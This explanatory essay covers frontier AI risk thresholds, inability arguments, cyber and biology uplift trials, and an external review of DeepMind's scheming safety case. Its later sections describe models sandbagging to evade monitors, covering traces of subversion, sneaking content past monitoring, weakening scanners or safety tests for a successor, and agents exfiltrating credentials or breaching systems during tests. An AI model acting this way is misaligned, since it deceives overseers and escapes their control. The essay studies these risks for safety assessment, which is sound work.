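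This choice fits some pathways better than others. Chin classes the weapons risk as linear because a malicious person uses a capable model and harm follows fairly directly. A linear pathway fails if any step is missing, so it makes sense to check whether the model has the ability that the pathway requires. Other risks are non-linear, with feedback loops and small failures that interact, and Chin recommends methods like STPA for those. There may be no single ability whose absence would rule out such a risk.

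Chin also separates harms that happen because a model is competent from harms that happen because it isn't. Sabotage and hijacking require an agent able to write effective harmful code, while the mistake route begins when the agent fails at something the company wanted. A better agent will probably make fewer errors per task, but the company may respond by giving it more tasks and checking fewer of them. This risk doesn't begin at a particular level of ability, so a list of dangerous capabilities is likely to leave it out.

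Chin also chose the six risks without a new search. Chin included weapons, cyber offence and sudden loss of control because developers already test for them, and added the others to cover different kinds of risk that people increasingly take seriously.

### Meta's framework

Developers use pathways to set their capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveyed how the industry body's members set theirs. Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that causes a financial crisis, and ask how AI might contribute, or start with a model's abilities and ask what could go wrong. The Forum thinks good threat modelling usually does both. This is roughly a fault tree combined with a failure mode analysis, though less formal than either.

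Meta, which starts from catastrophic outcomes and the pathways to them, calls its approach "outcomes-led". It writes the pathways up as threat scenarios, works out which abilities or tendencies a model would need, and tests for them. The company argues that outcomes make a more durable starting point because they change less than the abilities of models do. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* includes a risk only if it meets four criteria:

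- **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal pathway to the outcome and at least one scenario along it that Meta can simulate.
- **Catastrophic.** The harm would be large, devastating and possibly irreversible.
- **Net new.** Nobody could currently bring about the outcome as described without general-purpose AI, much as in OpenAI's test of the same name.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** The harm is felt at once, or becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

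The criteria exclude some serious harms even when the pathway is known. Meta acknowledges that a catastrophe could unfold gradually or be partly reversible and leaves such cases to its other safety processes. It also says it can't claim to have anticipated every threat scenario.

This framework replaced Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* in April 2026 and substantially changed the thresholds. The original thresholds, from February 2025, depended mainly on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being an essential controlling factor in the outcome. The new ones depend mainly on whether the model could "substantially contribute", meaning that it is a material factor. Under the old wording, Meta could argue that a model fell short of the threshold if attackers had some other way to do the same thing, but that argument is much weaker under the new wording.

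But the consequences of crossing a threshold became milder. The measure for the critical level used to be "Stop" and is now "Develop with Mitigations", and for the high level "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". In both cases Meta can proceed if it has validated safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower. So more models will probably cross the thresholds, and fewer will have to stop there. (The phrase "uniquely enable" survives in one part of the critical threshold, for a model whose risk Meta can't mitigate in the planned deployment.)

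Meta's first cyber outcome is a useful example because the company publishes most of the chain. The outcome is an easier or cheaper cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, though Meta gives no figure for either. In the scenario, the model helps attackers break into an organisation with ordinary security for much less money or time than they would need without frontier AI. The abilities required include planning an intrusion from start to finish and writing malware that evades common detection tools. Testers begin with simple hacking puzzles. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, with ten attempts at each, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise, they test the model on realistic corporate networks. Completing one attack there without setting off the standard alarms is an example of a result that would make it high-risk.

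For loss of control, the outcomes Meta lists are the loss of its ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and to monitor the model in operation, which aren't themselves harms. It explains that many of the eventual harms may not be foreseeable, while many of the pathways pass through the failure of the same few controls. In fault tree terms, Meta has treated an event that many branches share as the top of the tree. This covers pathways nobody has traced to the end, as long as they pass through that event. Meta connects the event to a catastrophe by assuming that a system nobody can control would eventually stop performing as intended and cause catastrophic harm.

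### How Google DeepMind and OpenAI derive thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels". To set one, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then finds the smallest set of abilities the model would need. The logic behind these thresholds is that a model without those abilities can't complete the paths. The company also sets "alert thresholds" for its tests, to warn it before a model reaches a critical level. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added lower "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe, or that may begin earlier.

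OpenAI starts with a threat model for each area it tracks and derives two thresholds from it. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing pathway to severe harm, while one at the Critical level opens a new kind of pathway with no ready precedent. OpenAI's criteria for choosing areas resemble Meta's but add that the risk must be measurable, meaning that the company can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm. This requirement is reasonable for a threshold that has to trigger a decision, but a plausible and severe pathway can be left out because nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI puts some such pathways in a separate research category.

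For cyberattacks, the three companies end up with quite different thresholds:

| | Harm the threshold stands for | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | The model could substantially contribute to a listed attack scenario |
| Google DeepMind | Harm at "severe scale" | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at that scale |
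| OpenAI, High | More attacks, as automation removes the limits on attackers | The model automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically |
| OpenAI, Critical | Catastrophe from attacks on military, industrial or OpenAI systems | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal alone |

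OpenAI's thresholds describe things a model can do, which a tester can try to observe. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to describing the outcome, but testers can't observe "expected harm" and must infer it. Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research are different. One is reached when a model has helped speed up AI progress well beyond historical rates, which could make several pathways to harm more dangerous, though it isn't harmful in itself.

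The companies also use different baselines. At the time of the Forum's survey, Anthropic compared risk before safeguards with what was possible in 2023, while Microsoft compared each model with tools currently available. The Forum calls the gradual build-up of risk under a moving baseline "risk creep", but it also worries that a fixed baseline would hold back a careful developer while less careful ones go ahead.

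OpenAI's Critical threshold has already affected a project. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra, a then upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI acted the day after it reached its initial conclusion, and it published no estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. A major advantage of capability thresholds is that a developer can act without first settling that chance, since an argument over whether it was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 could have gone on for months.

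But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes the slowdown that August to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not designated any other model as Critical, so the incident fell below the framework's threshold for halting development. OpenAI concluded that it needed a broader approach than the existing framework and promised to revise it.

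### What each translation loses

When a developer replaces an outcome with a list of pathways, the specification no longer covers any other route to the same loss. The clearest case in the running example is an honest mistake, where an obedient agent writes a bad line of code and causes another outage like CrowdStrike's. The three companies' catastrophic risk categories cover attackers who misuse a model, models that escape control, and rapid automation of AI research, but none clearly covers this mistake.

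Replacing a pathway with a capability removes most of the remaining steps. Let C mean that the model has the ability that pathway i needs. If the ability really is necessary, the harm can't arrive by that pathway without it, and so

$$P(H_i) = P(C)\,P(H_i \mid C) \le P(C)$$

A model that clearly lacks the ability therefore poses almost no risk by that pathway, but any doubt about whether it lacks the ability matters. Suppose the update company's tests leave a 5% chance that its agent can hide harmful code from reviewers. The tests alone then show only that the risk of sabotage is below 5%. To get the risk below 1 in 40,000, the company also has to show that the rest of the pathway has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of completing if the agent has the ability. That depends on whether the agent is inclined to sabotage, whether anyone stops the rollout and how much an outage costs, none of which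 appears in the threshold.

The bound also fails if the ability wasn't necessary. Suppose the company decides that sabotage requires code subtle enough to fool an expert who reads it carefully, but reviewers approve most changes without reading them. A far weaker agent could then carry out the sabotage. Google DeepMind's smallest set of abilities has the same limitation, because it is the smallest only for the main paths Google DeepMind foresaw.

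Once a model crosses a threshold, the bound is no longer useful, because P(C) is close to 1 and the risk could be almost anything. The developer must then bring back the information it left out. The Forum describes a second kind of threshold for this stage, which concerns whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. Google DeepMind, for instance, considers how well its safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, what rival models can already do, and how often related incidents have happened. It then decides whether the remaining risk is at "an acceptable level", without giving a number. Leaving out a number is common in the industry, and all twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate.

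## Testing a pathway at a step it needs

Once a developer has listed the pathways to a harm, it can test the model on a step that all of them require. If the model can neither do that step nor help anyone else do it, then it can't bring about the harm by any listed pathway. Buhl and colleagues sketched this kind of argument, called an inability argument, and Google DeepMind used one in its safety case on scheming.

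In the running example, sabotage requires the agent to write harmful code that gets past review. The company can test this by asking the agent to hide faults in a copy of its software, mixing the results in with ordinary updates, and counting how many the reviewers miss. If they miss none, the company might conclude that the agent can't carry out sabotage. That conclusion needs three premises:

- X is necessary. If reviewers read code but nobody checks configuration files, the agent can crash the machines without hiding any code.
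- The test measures X. Reviewers who know a trial is under way will probably read more carefully than usual.
- The test drew out the agent's full ability. A clumsy prompt, a trained refusal to write harmful code and deliberate underperformance can all look like inability.

The conclusion can be wrong only if at least one premise is false, so after a pass

$$P(\text{a listed pathway is open}) \le P(X \text{ isn't necessary}) + P(\text{the test doesn't measure } X) + P(\text{ability was left undrawn})$$

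If the company is 95% sure of each premise, the chance that a pathway is open could still be 15%, which is far too high for the argument to support a strict limit by itself.

Inability is also a matter of degree. If the reviewers catch all 200 planted faults, they could still be missing up to 1.5% of such faults, by the rule of three. An agent that could try 100 times without consequences would have up to a 78% chance of getting at least one fault through. If the company withdraws the agent the first time reviewers catch it, the chance stays at 1.5% or less, but the company is then relying on a safeguard as well as the agent's inability.

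The argument changes slightly when the danger is a person who misuses the model. Some people can already do X, and a model that is useless at X might still help them with the other steps. The model's failure at X therefore rules out the pathway only for people who would have needed help with X. Researchers call the help a model gives "uplift", and they usually measure it by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet.

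### The cyber template

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI worked through a complete inability argument for cyberattacks. Their top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They left out a numerical risk limit because tying test scores to one would suggest a precision that nobody has.

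They first divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. This division covers every possible attack by definition, but the inability argument applies only to the conventional half. Nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the developer instead monitors for novel attacks after release, promises to revise the safety case if one appears, and keeps an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters here. The harm might happen faster than anyone can respond, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its own product. (If the weights are public, it can't withdraw them at all.)

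The conventional half splits into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spare, who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The model must not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. The developer tests at least the "easiest" combinations, which need the least sophisticated abilities, but doesn't have to test them all, on the theory that a model that can't help with the easiest ones is unlikely to be dangerous in the others.

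Testers can't let a model attack a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks, which stand in for the real step. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver must break into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. One set tests whether the model can find flaws, and another tests whether it can exploit them. The pass mark is the score an apprentice would get, which the developer estimates by giving people the same puzzles or by asking experts. One defeater at this stage is that evaluators might choose tasks the model happens to be bad at, perhaps because the company is eager to release it.

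The argument rests on test results and evidence that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the AI model's abilities. Depending on the risk model, testers might run the AI model by itself, give it occasional hints, or have a person use it as an assistant. For sophisticated attackers, they should also improve the prompts, add tools, and train the model further on worked examples until more effort brings little improvement. Even then, a government might get more out of the model than the testers did by training it on a private collection of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the pass mark low enough to allow for this.

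### Where the weight falls

A proxy task can support an inability argument without being realistic, as long as it is easier than the real step. The designer of a capture-the-flag puzzle makes sure it has a solution, while a real system may have no flaw the attacker can reach. A model that can't solve simple puzzles therefore probably can't break into a power grid, but solving them all doesn't show that a model can. The premise that the test measures X is fairly strong while models fail easy tests, but it can't support an inability argument once they pass.

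Developers can also strengthen the premise on full ability by spending more on the tests or lowering the pass mark. The necessity premise is harder to support, because no score on a proxy task is evidence that the developer listed the right pathways. The template bases this premise on the claim that the developer found the easiest risk models, and supports that claim with expert judgement and outside review. Goemans and colleagues seem right to call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases.

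The "easiest first" rule can also fail, because a model's abilities needn't follow the human order of difficulty. A model might be little use to a beginner who can't tell its good advice from its bad, yet save an expert weeks of searching through code. A developer that tested only beginners would miss the help the model gives experts.

### Cyber inability after Astra

Within about a year, the template had become hard to apply, at least to the strongest models. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, from OpenAI, reports capture-the-flag scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and Astra reached the Critical level about six months later.

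Astra was tested far beyond the level of the template's apprentice. OpenAI reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks from known flaws. The company worried that Astra might have seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious browser-component flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

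Developers can no longer use an inability argument for cyberattacks with models like Astra, though it may still work for much weaker ones. The argument requires the developer to show that the model lacks the ability, and OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level. When OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, its safety case relied on safeguards such as trained refusals, restricted access and monitoring.

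The premise that a model shows its full ability in tests has also become harder to defend. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models of the time could sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. They expected further training on worked examples to expose most attempts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can sandbag without detection when testers push it to evade the company's monitors. This matters wherever a developer still wants to argue from a low score, because the model may be hiding an ability. It doesn't cast doubt on the finding that Astra is Critical, because a model can't easily fake a working attack.

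### From written tests to the laboratory

Biology shows best how far a proxy can be from the step it stands for, because researchers have tested models and people on tasks ranging from quizzes to laboratory work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most of the published multiple-choice tests are close to saturated, with models scoring well above human experts. Anthropic found that even its older Claude Sonnet 3.7 beat the experts' average of 22.1% on one test of virology knowledge. AISI found models up to 90% better than experts at written troubleshooting of laboratory experiments. Low scores on tests like these could once have supported an inability argument. Models now score too high for that, but their scores don't establish that they would help anyone in a laboratory.

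Uplift trials get closer to the real step by testing people. Four of them, in rough order of realism, compared novices or other participants who had AI models with people who had only the internet:

- *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used existing benchmarks. Ten people without a science background took the written tests over two months, and 47 with science and programming backgrounds did longer tasks on a computer.
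- AISI had non-experts write laboratory protocols and checked in a real laboratory whether these were feasible, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.
- Anthropic's trial, which it published in May 2025 with its Claude 4 models, gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The model-assisted groups used Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.
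- Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI for eight weeks in a laboratory, at tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The research group Active Site ran the trial.

| Trial | What participants had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Answer questions and complete computer tasks | About 4 times as accurate with AI |
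| AISI | Write a feasible protocol | Almost 5 times as likely with AI |
| Anthropic | Write a complete plan | Average score of 63% with Claude Opus 4, 25% without |
| Hong and colleagues | Complete three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% succeeded with AI, 6.6% without |

The ratios aren't strictly comparable because the measures differ, but AI clearly made a large difference to what people could write and little or no measurable difference to whether they finished the laboratory work.

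### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4's was 1.70 times. Opus 4 was under the lower limit, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the danger and released the model with stricter safeguards.

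This was sensible given how uncertain the ratio was. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 percentage points on both averages. If the two averages were off by that much in opposite directions, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3, a range that includes both limits. The upper limit also had an odd feature. Since the control group averaged 25%, even perfect plans would have been an uplift of only 4 times, so no model could have reached 5. (Anthropic had an alternative upper limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8.)

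A more basic problem is that an average score gives credit for partial success. A plan that gets most steps right but one fatally wrong might score well on a rubric and still never lead to harm. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, including the plans of people who had Opus 4. Anthropic called written trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real attempts, since they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence, but it kept similar limits to be cautious. Erring in this direction is right for an inability argument, because a person who can't write a workable plan even with help is unlikely to carry one out.

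Few developers had even this much evidence at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and listed a trial only for Anthropic.

### The laboratory trial

The trial by Hong and colleagues included much more of the real work. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions, had no teacher, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Those in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Both groups had four hours of training in using AI before the trial.

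Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. AI may still have helped, because with so few successes the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

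Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without (P = 0.059, just short of the usual standard for significance). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated the uplift for a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably gave a modest benefit, and a large one is unlikely for these people and models.

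Three findings help explain the wide gap between writing and doing. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task, and novices weren't well placed to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by copying than by reading. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture to a model.

That last figure bears directly on the premise about full ability. If the pathway begins with a novice, the ability that matters is what a novice can get from the model, even if an expert could get more. The objection that the trial failed to draw out what the models can do has more force for a determined attacker, who might practise for longer than eight weeks, and for newer models that need less skill from the user. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. AISI's internal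 studies support this caution, since they found that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

The trial also gives reason for caution about expert judgement, which the cyber template relies on to choose its risk models and proxy tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it, both far above the actual rates. Yet growing cells, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a mentor, was easier than expected. Anthropic had seen a hint of this in a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people, described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Anthropic found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet.

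Even the laboratory trial was a proxy for the real step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the researchers chose a virus that can't replicate by itself and is generally considered simpler to make than influenza. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, and didn't require participants to join the tasks into one continuous project. These choices made the work easier, so the low success rates are decent evidence that most novices would fail at the real step. But nine novices finished the core tasks, five of them without AI. The need for hands-on skill therefore stops most beginners, but a safety case would be wrong to assume it stops all of them.

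### What a pass covers

Once evaluators have named a pathway, they can test it right away. The update company can plant 200 faults and have an answer in a few weeks, without waiting for an incident record that it could never collect. If reviewers miss half the planted faults, the company also knows to improve review before giving the agent more work. More realistic tests take longer. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and the results came out the following February, after developers had released newer models.

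Passing the test gives no evidence about routes that avoid X. The update company could still lose $1 billion to an honest mistake. A group that recruits a trained biologist doesn't need a novice to learn laboratory skills. A trained biologist is also better at spotting a model's errors, so a trial with novices could miss most of the uplift. The cyber template has a similar gap. All its risk models begin with a human attacker, and Goemans and colleagues left AI models that act on their own to later research. In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents compromised another organisation's systems while taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests.

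## DeepMind's scheming safety case and its external review

The inability arguments for cyberattacks and biology concern people who misuse a model. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which makes an inability argument about a model that acts on its own. They wanted to rule out severe harm from scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer didn't intend. A model isn't scheming if it openly refuses an instruction or writes a bad line of code by mistake. Of the three routes to a $1 billion loss at the update company, only sabotage involves scheming.

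Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, lacked abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming. They considered three kinds of sabotage, in which the model corrupts code, research or people's decisions. With an inability argument, the developer doesn't have to show that the model's aims are good, which is much harder. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' tests, describes DeepMind's as covering capabilities but not propensities, meaning that they measure whether a model could scheme but not whether it is inclined to.

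In April 2026, six outside reviewers published a critique, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praised DeepMind for making its argument explicit and open-sourcing the tests, but concluded that the argument had serious gaps.

### The two abilities

The safety case has two premises:

- A misaligned model can cause severe harm only if it has both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge and seek out more.
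- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Requiring two abilities makes the argument stronger, because a model that lacks either one can't do the harm. Let S mean that the model has the stealth and A that it has the awareness. If both really are necessary, then

$$P(\text{severe harm}) \le P(S \text{ and } A)$$

Suppose the tests leave a 5% chance that the model has each ability. If the two probabilities are independent, the chance that it has both is 0.25%. But if either ability were enough by itself, the relevant figure would be the chance that it has at least one, which is 9.75%, or 39 times as high.

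The reviewers think either stealth or situational awareness could be enough on its own. A stealthy model with no situational awareness might find everything it needs in its instructions, and an aware model with no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. They therefore want DeepMind to show that the model lacks both. The doubts about the two sets of tests probably aren't independent, because if Gemini 2.5 Pro had deliberately underperformed, it could have done so on both.

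The "top human" standard comes from a comparison with employees. DeepMind reasoned that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as skilled as those people to do either. The argument holds only if ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, AI agents get at least as much oversight as employees, and agents resemble employees closely enough. DeepMind promised "threat modelling and examples" to support the argument, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph.

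The comparison also means that the argument depends on oversight as well as the agent's inability. If the update company stopped checking its agent's work, an agent with very little stealth could do enormous damage, even though its test scores would be the same.

For situational awareness, DeepMind cited "expert consensus", referring to a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra and a 2024 paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues. Neither establishes the minimum level a model would need, and Ngo and colleagues also describe ways a model's aims can go wrong without situational awareness. This seems a minor problem for a claim about scheming, since a model can hardly hide its aims from overseers it doesn't know about, but it is a bigger problem for a claim about every misaligned model.

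### The tests

Phuong and colleagues tested stealth in five ways. In one test, the model had to spot an opportunity for subversion, alter or delete the traces, and finish the cover-up undetected. In another, it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system missed it. A longer strategic task required it to break rules covertly. The other two tests were about patterns of oversight and influencing a person's decisions.

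Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the cover-up and monitoring tests, which the reviewers consider the most informative. The long task is harder to interpret because a model could fail it through bad planning. The decision test gave the least reassuring result, with current models swaying people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. The reviewers say this measures persuasion more than stealth. They are slightly inconsistent about the decision and oversight-pattern tests, treating them in one appendix as little evidence either way and in another as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

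Eleven further tests covered situational awareness. In nine of them, the model had to detect that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed many of them, but the reviewers count the eleven as only about three distinct tests.

The number of distinct tests makes a large difference to how much a failure means. Suppose an aware model had a 50% chance of failing any given test for an unrelated reason, such as clumsy use of its tools. It would fail eleven independent tests only once in 2,048 attempts, but it would fail three of them once in 8. (DeepMind was open about other weaknesses. It said readers should take the human comparison scores "with a pinch of salt" and called its pass marks "somewhat arbitrary".)

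### How the reviewers worked

The reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intended top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for writing and examining safety cases. The author breaks the top claim into smaller claims, justifies each step with an argument, and explains why each piece of evidence supports its claim. A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which can attack a claim directly or attack the connection between the claim and its evidence. Suppose the update company claims that its reviewers catch all harmful code. A harmful change they missed last month would show that the claim is false. If the reviewers knew they were in a trial, the claim might still be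 true, but the trial would no longer be good evidence for it.

The method aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. By that standard, a safety case with unresolved defeaters is unfinished. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists 20 defeaters and credits DeepMind with already identifying ten. DeepMind said the defeaters it had identified were important but expected the safety case to hold in the near future. DeepMind did not estimate the risk they posed or explain why that risk was acceptable.

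The criticism is fair, but the standard is very demanding. Two of the six reviewers, Bloomfield and the team's leader, Stephen Barrett, also worked on the trial safety case for the fictional company RobotCorp, and that case has open defeaters too. A strict rule against open defeaters could also tempt a developer to look for fewer.

The reviewers then wrote three counter-cases. A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case doesn't justify its conclusion, and it can succeed without showing that harm will occur. The reviewers argued that DeepMind relied too heavily on its tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the finished model without evidence about the organisation that built it. The third argument resembles Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI safety cases neglect decisions made during development. Feakins and colleagues also discuss a related idea, the "risk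 case", which Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected. Its proponents designed it to replace the safety case, whereas a counter-case challenges an existing one.

### What DeepMind left undefined

DeepMind worded its main claim as a template in which an unnamed model, in an unnamed deployment, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Nearly every part of the claim needed more detail.

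DeepMind gave no threshold for severe harm in the safety case. In a separate 2025 paper on its approach to safety, it had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers replied that without a societal consensus, DeepMind has to say what scale of harm its argument covers. Their own $1 billion threshold draws on a British government scale for assessing security risks and on New York's RAISE Act.

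The scope of the deployment was also unclear. DeepMind said it was internal, but that could mean within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. An agent that writes research code for one team could do far less damage than one that changes software on billions of phones, even if both had the same abilities.

Another question is what "the model" includes. The reviewers' own map of a deployed system has eleven components, including the people who assign and review the work, the software that assembles the model's instructions, and the model's memory, tools and monitors. DeepMind's tests mainly examined one component, the language model itself.

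The other components can supply some of the abilities that the model lacks. At the update company, an agent's instructions might reveal which files get a careful review, and its memory might carry what it learns from one task to the next. The agent might also split a harmful change into ten harmless-looking steps that no monitor connects. Tests of the model alone in single sessions would miss these abilities.

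### Routes to harm without either ability

The reviewers independently analysed how a model used inside Google could cause severe harm. They distinguished pathways in which the model causes harm directly from "precursor" pathways, in which it weakens the company's defences and a later model causes the harm.

For example, a misaligned model might make a code scanner skip certain files, or slightly loosen the scoring of a safety test. Months later, a more capable successor could pass the weakened test and exploit code that the scanner skipped. The reviewers rated the plausibility of this kind of pathway as low to moderate but rising. They thought stealth would help but generally wouldn't be necessary, because AI produces more code than people can carefully check. Defences could also erode with an aligned model, if staff delegate more and more work until nobody understands the system well enough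 to intervene. The reviewers considered this highly plausible without strong oversight.

They also worked through three scenarios in which an employee's mistake opens the way to harm:

| Scenario | What goes wrong | Abilities the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test environment | A researcher gives an agent a privileged account and open internet access; it sends credentials outside the company and sets up there | Cybersecurity and long-term planning |
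| Coding assistant | An agent changes a configuration, a reviewer approves it, and cloud services fail under normal load | Writing and changing code |
| Security tool | An engineer rushes through an agent's patch, which contains a flaw that attackers later find | Cybersecurity, and writing and changing code |

The reviewers classed stealth and situational awareness as helpful but not necessary in all three scenarios. The coding assistant is the clearest example, since an agent with no bad intentions could easily cause that outage. The test environment is less convincing, because an agent that sends credentials to an outside server is presumably pursuing a goal, and the stealth tests measure something close to whether anyone would notice. But the scenario isn't far-fetched, since the Hugging Face incident also happened during a test.

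The reviewers generated their pathways by group brainstorming, developed four of them, and rated their plausibility in words rather than assigning probabilities. That is enough to show that DeepMind's list was incomplete, which was the purpose of the exercise, but not how much risk the missing pathways add.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

To test DeepMind's premise about oversight, the reviewers looked for real cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused great harm without unusual stealth. They considered the CrowdStrike outage and the Knight Capital trading loss especially clear examples. In both, a company deployed a faulty change through its normal channels, and nobody needed to hide anything.

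Both were accidents, so it isn't obvious that they refute a claim about misaligned models. DeepMind's argument contains several claims, and CrowdStrike affects them differently:

| Claim | What CrowdStrike shows |
|---|---|
| People under default oversight cannot cause severe harm | False as worded, if a loss of $1 billion counts as severe |
| A misaligned model could not cause severe harm | Doubtful wherever a model can ship a similar change |
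| A scheming model needs top human-level stealth to cause severe harm | Weaker, because a disastrous change can get through without any |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Nothing |

An accident shows that some disastrous changes get past review, but not that a scheming model could reliably produce one. Suppose one line of honest code in ten million causes a billion-dollar outage. A model trying to cause one can choose its fault, so its chances per attempt would presumably be better, but the accident record doesn't show whether they would be 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. A clumsy schemer might also reveal its plan in written reasoning that a monitor reads, a risk an honest engineer doesn't face. The CrowdStrike outage is therefore good evidence against the claim that a scheming model cannot cause such harm, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it is very unlikely to. The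 second claim is closer to the wording in DeepMind's abstract, which describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of such harm.

Whether the CrowdStrike outage counts as severe enough harm also depends on the reviewers' threshold. The outage's estimated cost in the UK alone is well above that threshold. DeepMind could reply that an outage of that size didn't "significantly harm humanity", and nothing in its safety case would settle the disagreement.

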